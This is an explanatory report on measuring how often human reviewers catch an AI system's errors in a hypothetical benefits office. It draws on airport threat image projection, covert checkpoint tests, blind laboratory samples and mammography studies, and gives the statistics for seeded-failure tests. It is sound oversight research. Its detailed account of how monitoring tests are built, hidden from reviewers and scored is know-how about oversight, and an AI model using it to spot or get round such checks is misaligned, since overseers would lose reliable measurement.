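Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,500 claims. The first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 of these are the same errors. A third person has confirmed that they are all real. If the reviewers work independently, the second reviewer's 20 errors are a fair test of the first, who found 16 of them. That gives an estimated catch rate for the first reviewer of

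16 ÷ 20 = 80%

If the first reviewer's 24 errors are 80% of the total, the total is

24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

The second reviewer caught 16 of the 24 errors the first reviewer found, a catch rate of 67%. Together they found 28 different errors (24 + 20 − 16) out of an estimated 30 (24 × 20 ÷ 16), so an estimated two errors escaped both.

Reviewers are independent only if they work separately and the second is no more likely to find the errors the first found than any others. That last condition is rarely met. A claimant's age entered as 7 is easy for everyone to spot, while an outdated salary with no date on it is hard for everyone. When reviewers find the same errors easy, their lists overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low and the catch rates too high.

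The bias can be large. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy ones that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 50 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 50 errors, and 41 of these are found by both. The formula estimates 61 errors and a catch rate of 82%, although there are 100 errors and each reviewer caught half. If another 50 errors left no trace in the files, both reviewers would miss them all and the estimate would stay the same.

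Reviewers with different specialities can produce the opposite bias. If one is good at spotting errors in income and the other in medical evidence, their lists overlap less and the formula overestimates the number of errors. In most offices, though, reviewers have the same training and use the same screen, so the estimate is more likely to make them look better than they are. It is safest to read the 30 as "probably at least 30" and the 80% as "probably at most 80%".

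### Too few failures in the sample

A more basic problem is that random samples contain few failures when failures are rare. If 2% of recommendations were wrong, a sample of 500 claims would contain about 10 wrong ones, though by chance it might contain anywhere from 4 to 16. If the first reviewers had caught 3 out of 10, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%, so the office could not tell whether its reviewers caught most failures or almost none.

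It can do better by treating overrides and approvals separately. Suppose it checks all 54 overrides, confirms that they were justified, and takes its 500 claims from the 9,946 approvals. It should expect about 7 missed failures in the sample, which scales up to about 139 among all the approvals. The estimated catch rate would then be 28%, close to the true 27%. But the sample could easily contain 4 missed failures by chance, which would give an estimate of 40%, or 11, which would give 20%.

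To collect about 100 wrong recommendations, the office would have to decide 5,000 claims again, which would take more than 400 hours. It could spread the work over ten months, but the software, the staff and the mix of claims may change in that time, and the result would then be an average over several different situations.

The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If only 20 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain one wrong recommendation on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To measure how often its reviewers catch failures, an office with a system this accurate can either re-decide tens of thousands of claims or show the reviewers known failures.

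## What have airports, laboratories and other inspectors learned from planted cases?

Real bombs are so rare that an airport could wait years to find out whether its screeners would notice one. Airports and laboratories avoid such waits by planting cases whose answers they already know. The idea predates airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent called it a frequent suggestion for radar operators and industrial inspectors, as Schwaninger and Wales note in a study of screener training. More recently, Pistillo and colleagues cited airport and laboratory tests as precedents for testing the people who oversee AI agents.

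### Weapons that exist only on the screen

In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the machine responds at once:

- If the screener presses the button and the weapon was a projection, a message confirms the catch. The screener then looks at the bag again without the weapon.
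- If the screener presses the button and there was no projection, a message gives that answer too, and staff inspect the bag.
- If the screener does not respond in time, a message reports the miss.

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a second version for suitcases that go into the hold. Screeners of these suitcases often sit away from the passengers, so the software can show them an image of a whole bag that does not exist, with or without a bomb in it. The harmless bags are clean controls that let the airport count false alarms.

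That count is not available for cabin bags, because the screener can see the luggage on the belt and would notice an invented bag. When a screener stops a real bag, the machine records an alarm without a projection, even if the bag contained something forbidden. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 cabin screeners. A screener who stops nearly a fifth of all bags can have a high catch rate without being good at recognizing forbidden items.

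File review is more like screening hold baggage in this respect. Reviewers in the hypothetical benefits office rarely meet a claimant, so the office could give them complete made-up files, some sound and some faulty, and measure how often they pass a faulty file or flag a sound one.

### How many projections make a fair score?

Software picks the projections at random, so one screener may get ten obvious pistols while another gets ten bombs hidden behind laptops. Scores are fair only once each screener has seen enough projections for this luck to average out. Psychologists measure how far it has averaged out with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. They estimate reliability by splitting each person's results into two halves and checking whether the people who did well in one half also did well in the other.

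The scores of Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners had low reliability. The correlation between odd-day and even-day scores was 0.19 after one month and 0.33 after seven. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The cabin images were so easy that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, which left little difference between screeners to measure. The hold images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, so luck affected the scores less.

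Twenty years later, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 cabin screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability grew with the number of projections as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. If 93 projections give a reliability of 0.7, twice as many give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. The number that the airport needed for each screener roughly doubled over the four years:

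| Period | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Last half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |

Specialists accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the person. In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners had seen too few projected threat images for their scores to reach 0.8.

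This is a problem for airports that act on the scores quickly. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most airport checkpoints, requires screeners to meet a monthly target. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 345 projections per half-year, or about 58 a month, so one month's scores would not have reached a reliability of even 0.7. TSA screeners may see more projections each month, but a target like this could easily send people for retraining because of one unlucky month.

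The requirement grew because the average score rose to around 90% and the screeners' scores clustered near the top. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or learned to recognise the images. A screener who stayed for all four years would have seen about 2,760 projections from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. The libraries held four views of every object, so each object would have appeared several times, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and they advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

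### Do good scores mean that screeners catch real weapons?

Buser and colleagues compared the projection scores with 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which means a chance of about 85% compared with the average of 79%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger study is better evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners find real items.

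But the projection scores were higher than the covert results. In a 2022 study at an international airport, Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, for instance because of visible artifacts. A projected gun with an odd outline is easier to spot than a real one, so a screener who scores 90% wouldn't necessarily find 90% of real weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing one screener with another or this year with last year.

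The difficulty of the planted item mattered more than the screener's score. Buser and colleagues' coefficients imply that a typical screener at one checkpoint had about an 82% chance of finding a gun in the easiest class of test and a 35% chance in the hardest. An airport could therefore change its catch rate by tens of percentage points just by changing which tests it ran. Staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after learning its result, which may have exaggerated the gap between easy and hard tests.

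### Does projection keep screeners alert?

Airports project weapons to measure screeners' performance, but they also hope that frequent projections and instant feedback will keep screeners attentive, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. Buser and colleagues describe this second aim but did not test whether projections achieve it.

There is little evidence on whether projection keeps screeners attentive. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which checkpoint screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting projected weapons after ten minutes. Projection evidently did not prevent the decline, but the decline might have been worse without it. To find out, an airport would have to switch projection off at randomly chosen checkpoints and compare screeners' covert test results there with those at the other checkpoints.

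Instant feedback can also do harm. Buser and colleagues repeat Schwaninger's 2009 warning that if screeners only ever meet projected weapons, they may come to treat "no projection here" as "no weapon here". In fact, an apparent threat that the software did not insert is either a false alarm or a real weapon. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who objects to a claim and learns that it is not a test might conclude that the objection was mistaken, even though a real claimant needs it to stand.

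### What covert tests at US checkpoints found

The best-known covert tests are those of the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, who is independent of the TSA.

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has made public little of what it found in covert tests of airport screening. Inspector general John Roth told Congress in *TSA* (2015) that auditors without special training had run tests at eight airports of different sizes. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport, and he attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. DHS OIG's unclassified summary (2015) withholds both the number of tests and the results. After another round of tests, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again reported weaknesses in screeners' performance,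 equipment and procedures, but gave no figures.

The famous failure rates from airport screening tests come from leaks. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that the TSA had failed 67 of 70 tests, citing officials briefed on the results. *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reported that government officials had confirmed the number to CNN. The inspector general has never published it. The news reports also said the tests covered "dozens" of airports, while Roth said eight, so at least some details changed before publication. For the 2017 round, an unnamed source told ABC News that the failure rate was above half and that 80% was "in the ballpark".

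If the 2015 leak is right, the checkpoints stopped 3 of 70 items, or 4%. At the European airport, screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and scored even higher on projections. The gap is probably due to the two sets of tests measuring different things. Secrecy cannot explain it, since both sets were covert. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the inspector general's testers hid the items on their bodies. They were testing body scanners, the software that marks suspicious areas on an outline of the passenger, and the officers who then had to search those areas. The tests did not measure how well officers read X-ray images of bags.

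The covert tests also measured the whole checkpoint, including its equipment. If a scanner does not mark a simulated explosive, the officer beside it has nothing to respond to, and the test still counts as failed. In the terms used for the benefits office, the covert tests gave an end-to-end catch rate, while projection scores give a catch rate for one person at one step. The office could run both kinds of test by placing some invented claims directly on a reviewer's screen and sending others through the post as paper forms. The posted forms would also test the office scanner that sometimes loses page 4.

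### Tests that stop being secret

The TSA also runs covert tests of its own, about 6,500 a year according to GAO, mostly with local people playing the passengers. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on the local ones.

The TSA was still investigating the cause of the gap when GAO reported, but officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had detection rates that seemed too high compared with other airports' results on the same tests. Staff at a small airport said they struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise, and they borrowed people from the National Guard and the FBI. The gap shrank after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with the airports more often. Familiar faces are less of a problem in a benefits office, but reviewers could learn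 to recognise an invented claimant from a case number out of sequence or a lack of earlier correspondence.

A failed test is useful only if someone fixes the fault it reveals. The TSA did not require airports to act on the recommendations in its twice-yearly test reports, or check whether they had. In a later audit, GAO (2019) found that the TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start fixing a weakness exposed by covert tests.

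### Declared and blind samples in laboratories

Laboratories have compared open and secret tests more directly. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends a laboratory samples with known contents and marks the answers. US law requires this of clinical laboratories for many kinds of test, typically with five samples three times a year. Staff must handle the samples as they would a patient's, but the samples are usually declared as tests, so a worried manager can give them to the best analyst or check the answers with extra care.

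In "Crisis in Drug Testing" (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control described tests of 13 laboratories that screened urine for methadone clinics. The laboratories received some samples by post that were identified as tests, and also blind samples, which the clinics submitted as if they came from patients. They did significantly worse on the blind samples. Individual laboratories missed from none to all of the blind samples containing cocaine, and from none to a third of those containing methadone. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

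Drug-testing equipment has improved greatly since 1985, so those error rates are mainly of historical interest. The gap between the two kinds of sample is still relevant because it came from how staff behaved when they knew they were being checked.

Forensic laboratories mostly use declared tests. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, only about one in ten publicly funded US crime laboratories used blind tests in 2014. The Houston Forensic Science Center began a blind programme in 2015. Its quality staff prepare mock evidence, such as a blood sample with a known amount of alcohol or cartridge cases from a known gun, and submit it through the usual channels as a normal police case.

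Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020) reported that Houston's staff had submitted 973 blind samples by 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them and identified only 51 as tests. Some analysts may have kept suspicions to themselves, but the result shows that a busy laboratory can run blind tests for years without analysts noticing most of them.

Two later studies of the Houston programme show how hard it can be to score examiners' answers. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) studied 376 planted fingerprints. The examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they made other kinds of error. When the right person was in the fingerprint database, the software listed that person as a candidate in only 42% of searches. An examiner's score should leave out the other searches, because the list contained no correct candidate to choose.

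In the firearms section, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) found no wrong answers among 570 conclusions. But where the true answer was "same gun" or "different gun", examiners answered "inconclusive" 40% of the time. Some of the bullets were probably too damaged to compare, and for those "inconclusive" was the right answer. But an examiner who used it to avoid every difficult comparison would also have given no wrong answers. A benefits office that gave its reviewers a third option, such as "cannot decide on this evidence", would have to decide in advance which planted files deserved that answer.

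### Test sets for people who read mammograms

Breast screening programmes can compare readers' test scores with their results on real patients, because biopsies and later check-ups eventually reveal most cancers. In the UK, people who read screening mammograms take a test called PERFORMS twice a year, with 60 difficult cases of known outcome in each round. The readers know they are being tested, and many of the cases show cancer, whereas fewer than 1% of women who attend screening have it.

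Chen, James and colleagues (2020) compared the PERFORMS test results of 452 readers with their real screening records over three years. Readers who found more cancers in the test also tended to find more in practice, and those with unusually poor test results found fewer real cancers than their colleagues. This supports using the test to identify readers who may need help. However, the test doesn't measure a reader's true catch rate. With 452 readers, even a weak correlation will be statistically significant.

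In the most informative experiment, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. If the hospital had relied on the session alone, it would have underestimated its miss rate by more than half.

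People sometimes perform worse in a test than at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had earlier read in the clinic. Their overall accuracy was better in the clinic. They may have taken more care when a patient depended on the answer. The choice of cases may also have favoured the clinic, since a cancer is more likely to end up in a collection of known cases if someone found it the first time. Even so, an office cannot assume that reviewers' accuracy in a test session is always an upper limit on their accuracy at work.

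For AI review, the study by Evans and colleagues is the strongest argument for planting faults in the ordinary queue instead of sending reviewers to a test room. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the faults in a test set of 100 claims with 50 faults than in the office's ordinary work, where only 2% of recommendations are wrong. The test set would still be quick to run, and it might show which reviewers need training.

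### Cases without an agreed answer

Airport testers know that a bag contains a gun because they put it there, and laboratory staff know what they added to a sample, so everyone can agree on the correct answer. But the outcome of a disputed benefit claim may depend on whether someone can walk 200 metres "reliably", and two experienced assessors who read the same file may disagree. If the office planted that file with "pay" as the correct answer, it would count a refusal as a missed failure, even though the reviewer may have applied the rules reasonably.

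If the office planted only faults of fact, such as a missing page or someone else's payslip, every case would have a clear answer. But the office would learn nothing about how well reviewers catch errors of judgement, and the score could mislead. Suppose the office has 150 detectable failures, of which 100 are faults of fact and 50 are clear misjudgements. If reviewers catch 45 of the faults of fact and 9 of the misjudgements, they catch 54 in all, or 36%. A test of only faults of fact would give 45%.

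The office could also plant some misjudgements if several experts had decided the files independently and all reached the same answer. This would test reviewers only on the plainest misjudgements. Borderline claims have no correct answer to plant, so for those the office can only measure how often its reviewers disagree with experienced colleagues.

AI failures also change faster than weapons do. A pistol looks much the same on an X-ray from year to year, so an airport can reuse a test image until screeners recognise it. An update to the benefits software might fix the missing pages but cause the software to confuse two claimants who share a name. Reviewers could then score well on last year's planted faults while missing most of the software's new faults.

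## How is a seeded-failure test designed, run and scored?

Because AI failures change with each software update, an office testing its reviewers has to plant the failures its software currently produces. The invented benefits office plants 60 faulty claims and 240 sound ones among its ordinary work over three months. Each of its five reviewers receives 12 of the faulty claims and 48 of the sound ones.

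### Building the faulty claims

The office starts from real failures, which it can find in successful appeals, in claims that experienced staff decided again, and in the software team's fault reports. Suppose the 150 detectable failures in a typical month consist of 50 each of missing pages, stale data (such as the salary from a job the claimant has left) and silent defaults (such as a failed query that appears as "previous claims: 0"). The office builds seeds of all three types.

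Old claims with an undisputed outcome are a good starting point. A tester replaces the claimant with an invented one, removes page 4 and runs the file through the real AI system. If the system now recommends refusing a claim that the office should pay, the tester has a seed. If it still recommends paying, the file can't be used as a seed. The real system also produces the summary and wording that reviewers usually see, whereas a recommendation written by the tester might stand out.

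Seeds of one type should differ from each other. Lijo, testing an AI reviewer of financial briefs, planted figures from the wrong period or another company, and figures with two digits swapped. If the benefits office planted 20 copies of the same missing page, it would mostly learn whether reviewers notice that that page is missing.

It is easy to make seeds too obvious. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. The first batch was too basic to measure the systems. Litvak made the errors harder to catch by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. The best system then caught 71 of the 100, and the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Because these reviewers were AI systems, the scores do not transfer to people. The office still has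 good reason to try its seeds on a few colleagues first and to include missing information as well as wrong information.

Test designers can also grade the seeded failures by difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error. The grades are hard to compare across types, since a "subtle" error in a citation may be easier to find than a "subtle" error in an equation.

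Each seed should contain only one fault, because a reviewer who finds one serious problem may not look for others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). Reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of them on average. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from another BMJ experiment, which put eight errors in one paper, described listing three fatal flaws, telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering to look more closely if they wanted. Counting errors would score that reviewer 3 out of 8, even though the verdict on the paper was right. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who finds a missing page can send the file back without checking the salary.

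### Checking the seeds and the clean controls

An expert must be able to find each fault using only the information available to the reviewer. The office can check this with the blind reading it used in its information audit. Suppose it builds 75 faulty claims and two experts read them separately. If 60 of the faults are found by at least one expert, the office plants only those 60 claims, because missing any of the other 15 would not be evidence against a reviewer.

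*Tampered ML* (2026) used a different check for flaws planted in machine-learning experiments. People saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They were then told what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. This is a good way to confirm that a flaw matters, but it cannot show that a reviewer could find the flaw in a single file, because a flaw such as a missing page is obvious when the complete version is there for comparison.

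The 240 sound claims are the clean controls. They should match the faulty ones in length, type of benefit and recommendation, and also have invented claimants. If only the faulty files had invented claimants, a reviewer who learned to recognise those claimants could flag every faulty file without finding the fault in it.

Experts have to read the controls too, because a file in which nobody planted a fault may still contain one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a test of an AI checker on 90 errors planted in research papers. The researchers calculated its detection rate from those errors alone, leaving out any mistakes already in the papers. Without that check in the benefits office, a reviewer who found a real mistake in a "clean" claim would be marked as raising a false alarm. At the experts' average of 4.9 minutes a file, two people each reading all 315 files would spend about 51 hours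 in total.

### Planting the claims without affecting anyone

Planting failures makes them more common, which can raise the catch rate, so the office plants them gradually. Adding 20 seeds and 80 controls a month raises the prevalence of failures from 2% to about 2.2%. Planting all 300 claims in one week would nearly double the prevalence, to 3.9%, and make the score a less reliable guide to ordinary weeks.

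Software assigns the test claims to reviewers at random and spreads the claims over the day. Each one needs a case number from the normal sequence, plausible dates and some earlier correspondence, so that nothing marks it as a test.

Every planted claim must be stopped before it leads to a payment, a letter or any other action. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when this can be done without affecting individuals or harming the reviewers' performance. In the benefits office, the software that sends payments and letters blocks any case number on the testers' list. As a backup, the invented claimants have unusable bank details and a postal address that belongs to the office. Every evening, someone checks that all the planted claims decided that day have been withdrawn. Before the test begins, the office runs a few planted claims through the whole process to make sure nothing is sent.

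Planted claims can affect work outside the test in ways that are easy to forget. A conscientious reviewer might report an invented claimant to the fraud team, or call a number listed for an invented employer that belongs to someone real. The office also has to remove the planted claims from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the AI. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, warns that reviewers' mistakes can introduce errors into an AI system's future decisions, and planted claims could do the same.

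If a seeded failure escaped from this test, the likely damage would be a stray letter or a false entry in a shared database. In a hospital, a scan with a planted tumour could end up in a real patient's record. Testers should never put a fault into a real person's live file. Where they cannot rule out serious harm, they should use a separate copy of the system and accept that reviewers may behave differently there.

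Even if nothing escapes, a test takes reviewers' time away from the public's real claims. At 4.2 minutes each, the 300 planted claims take up 21 hours.

### Recording and explaining the results

The office should define a catch before it sees any results. A reviewer might reverse a wrong refusal because of an unrelated worry about the claimant's address. That would protect the claimant, but the reviewer would not have found the fault. Another might ask for the missing page without choosing "pay" or "refuse", which ought to count as a catch. The office here counts a catch when the reviewer objects and gives a reason that matches the fault. A scorer who does not know the reviewer's name compares the reason with the fault. This matching needs care, since Litvak used an AI model for it and found that the first methods were too simple.

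The ICO's guidance also asks organisations to write a test plan, including the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. Writing the plan in advance makes it harder to change the target afterwards.

For every planted claim, the software records the reviewer's response, the time they took and the evidence they opened. The record of opened evidence helps explain a miss, but only if it names each document, because an entry of "checked" would not show whether the reviewer opened the relevant one.

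When the test ends, the office tells reviewers which claims it planted, privately shows each of them what they caught and missed, and asks why. A reviewer may explain that the scan takes 40 seconds to load or that a supervisor has told them not to query salaries. The office then retires the seeds, since reviewers now know them.

### Scoring the benefits-office test

The five reviewers produce these results:

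| | Objected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Clean controls | 12 | 228 | 240 |

Their catch rate is 22 ÷ 60, or 36.7%, and their false-alarm rate is 12 ÷ 240, or 5%. Another set of 60 seeds would probably have given a slightly different catch rate, so the office should report a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions. If p is the observed rate and n the number of cases, its limits are

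[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 22 out of 60, the interval runs from about 26% to 49%. For 12 out of 240, it runs from about 3% to 9%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. If reviewers caught all 60 seeds, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the office could be certain that they would never miss one.

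The office would need about four times as many seeds to halve the width of the interval. If new training raised the true catch rate from 37% to 50%, the office would need more than 200 seeds both before and after the training to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With two rounds of 60 seeds, it could easily miss the improvement.

### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

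Once the office has a false-alarm rate from the clean controls, it can calculate its reviewers' sensitivity and criterion. In signal detection theory, a reviewer objects when their suspicion of a claim passes a threshold, called the criterion.

The two rates determine the threshold. Reviewers object to 5% of the sound claims, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.64 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average sound claim. Reviewers object to 36.7% of the faulty claims, so the threshold is 0.34 standard deviations above the average faulty claim.

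Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages:

d′ = 1.64 − 0.34 = 1.30

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the threshold. The midpoint is 0.65 standard deviations above the average sound claim, so

c = 1.64 − 0.65 = 0.99

A d′ of 0 would mean that reviewers could not tell faulty claims from sound ones, and a c of 0 would mean that they had no bias towards objecting or approving. These reviewers can partly tell the claims apart, but they want a lot of evidence before they object. With this many cases, the 95% intervals are about 0.9 to 1.7 for d′ and 0.8 to 1.2 for c.

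Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial to oversight, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and what they call response bias, the tendency to report an error on given evidence. An office that knows both can choose a suitable fix. If managers encourage reviewers to object more readily, and c falls to 0.5 while d′ stays at 1.30, the catch rate rises to 56%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 12.5%. Each month, reviewers then catch about 29 more failures and challenge about 730 more correct recommendations, or 25 for each extra catch. If a clearer screen raised d′ to 2 instead, they could catch 64% of failures without exceeding the original false-alarm rate.

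Earlier examples assumed for simplicity that reviewers never object to a correct recommendation. Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, they would object to about 490 correct recommendations a month as well as catching 54 failures. If every objection reversed the decision, the review would create far more errors than it removed. The office therefore needs a second person to check objections before any decision is changed.

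Litvak's test had no such controls, which makes its catch rates hard to compare. The AI tool Reviewer3 caught 30 planted errors in 125 comments, while one version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 in 704. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were justified.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the formulas in more detail in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. d′ cannot be calculated when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens with individual reviewers. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of cases in each group. A reviewer who caught 4 of 12 seeds and raised no false alarms on 48 controls would then have a d′ of about 1.9. One false alarm would lower it to 1.5. A single response can change the score that much, which is a good reason not to rank reviewers on one test.

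### Why a perfect score needs 59 seeds

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of detectable failures. The smallest test that can provide it is one in which they miss none. If their true miss rate is m, and each seed is an independent trial, the chance of catching all n seeds is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 5%, reviewers would catch 58 out of 58 about 5.1% of the time, and 59 out of 59 about 4.9% of the time. A perfect score on 59 seeds is therefore just enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Stricter claims need many more seeds:

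| Miss rate to rule out | Seeds needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The "rule of three" approximates the upper limit as 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that seeing no harm does not prove there is none, and that it matters how thoroughly anyone looked. With planted failures, it also matters how hard they were to catch, so a perfect score on 59 blatant faults supports a claim about blatant faults only.

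Good reviewers can easily fail such a test. If they miss 2% of failures, they have only a 30% chance of catching all 59. The office could allow one miss by planting 93 seeds, but it has to choose the number beforehand. If it planted 59 and added another 34 after seeing a miss, it would give the reviewers two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

### Why results from the same reviewer count for less

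The calculations so far treat 60 seeds as 60 separate pieces of evidence. But the 12 results from one reviewer tend to resemble each other, because a reviewer who never opens scans will overlook most of the missing pages. Suppose the five reviewers caught 7, 6, 5, 3 and 1 of their 12 seeds. If the office wants to predict how other reviewers, such as next year's recruits, would do, it has a sample of only five people.

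Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the number of cases needed:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of seeds per reviewer, and r measures how alike one reviewer's results are. r is 0 if it makes no difference who reviews a claim and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. For these five reviewers r is about 0.1, so the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1. The 60 seeds therefore give about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the interval for the catch rate widens from 26–49% to roughly 22–55%. With so few reviewers, even the wider interval is probably too narrow.

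Giving the same five people more seeds helps little. With 60 seeds each, or 300 in all, the office would have the equivalent of only about 43 independent seeds. Testing 11 reviewers on 12 seeds each would be better, giving the equivalent of about 63 independent seeds.

If the office only wants to know how these five reviewers perform, and they share the real work equally, differences between them do not add this uncertainty and the original interval is reasonable. Similarly, if one person catches all 59 seeds, that is good evidence about that person but very little evidence about the team.

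### Reporting by type and allowing for the real mix

An overall catch rate can hide a type of failure that reviewers almost never catch. The office planted 20 seeds of each type:

| Type of failure | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing page | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Stale data | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18–57% |
| Silent default | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5–36% |

Reviewers are clearly worse at noticing silent defaults than missing pages, and the easiest fix might be to label every default value. The result for stale data is less certain because its interval overlaps the other two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends reporting a separate result and interval for each class of fault, though it discusses tests of AI systems that check software.

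The overall rate depends on how many seeds of each type the office planted. To estimate the catch rate in real work, the office should multiply the catch rate for each type by that type's share of real failures and add the results. The three types were equally common when the office ran the test, so this reweighting leaves the overall rate at 36.7%.

Now suppose a software update prevents most missing pages. There are now 10 detectable failures of that type a month, along with 50 cases of stale data and 50 silent defaults. If reviewers are as good at spotting each type as before, they should catch

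(10 × 60%) + (50 × 35%) + (50 × 15%) = 31

of the 110 failures, or 28%. Their catch rate has fallen, although they have not become any worse and claimants are better off. The number of detectable failures that slip past them has dropped from 95 to 79. The interval around the 28% runs from about 16% to 40%, even if the office knows the new mix exactly.

The best source for the mix of failure types is a random sample of claims that experts have decided again, but such samples usually contain too few failures to show the mix reliably. Litvak, who spread the planted errors evenly across categories, suggests working backwards from the errors that checkers find. If reviewers catch 15% of silent defaults and found 6 last month, there were probably about 40. This method fails for any type of error that reviewers never catch, because there are no catches to scale up.

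### Failures that nobody thought to plant

The office can plant only the types of failure it knows about. It built its list from appeals, repeat decisions and fault reports, so the list omits any failure that leads to no appeal and leaves no trace in the file. For example, the AI might misread a word that doctors in one town use for a common illness. A test built from missing pages, stale data and silent defaults would give the same score whether reviewers caught all of those misreadings or none. Reweighting the score cannot fix this, because the office doesn't know how often reviewers catch the unknown type or what share of real failures it makes up.

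The office can shrink this gap by asking people outside the software team to invent failures, and by adding new types found in random samples of real decisions. But it should describe its result as a catch rate for the types it tested, and list those types.

Unfair treatment is hard to plant for another reason. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that a tester has to choose a standard of fairness before calling an output an error. Also, if an AI system refuses women slightly more often than equally qualified men, each refusal may look defensible on its own. The evidence comes from comparing many files, and a reviewer deciding one claim never sees that comparison.

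### Do reviewers behave normally during the test?

The main reason to doubt a good score is that real failures may be harder to catch than planted ones. The office can check this by comparing miss rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on an AI system's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. In the benefits office, reviewers miss 96 of 150 real detectable failures (64%) and 38 of 60 seeds (63%), a ratio of about 1. If they had missed only 32% of the seeds, the ratio would be 2, which could mean that the seeds were too easy or that the AI's own errors came with unusually persuasive explanations. In practice, the office would have only a rough estimate of the real miss rate from its repeat decisions, so it could detect only a large difference.

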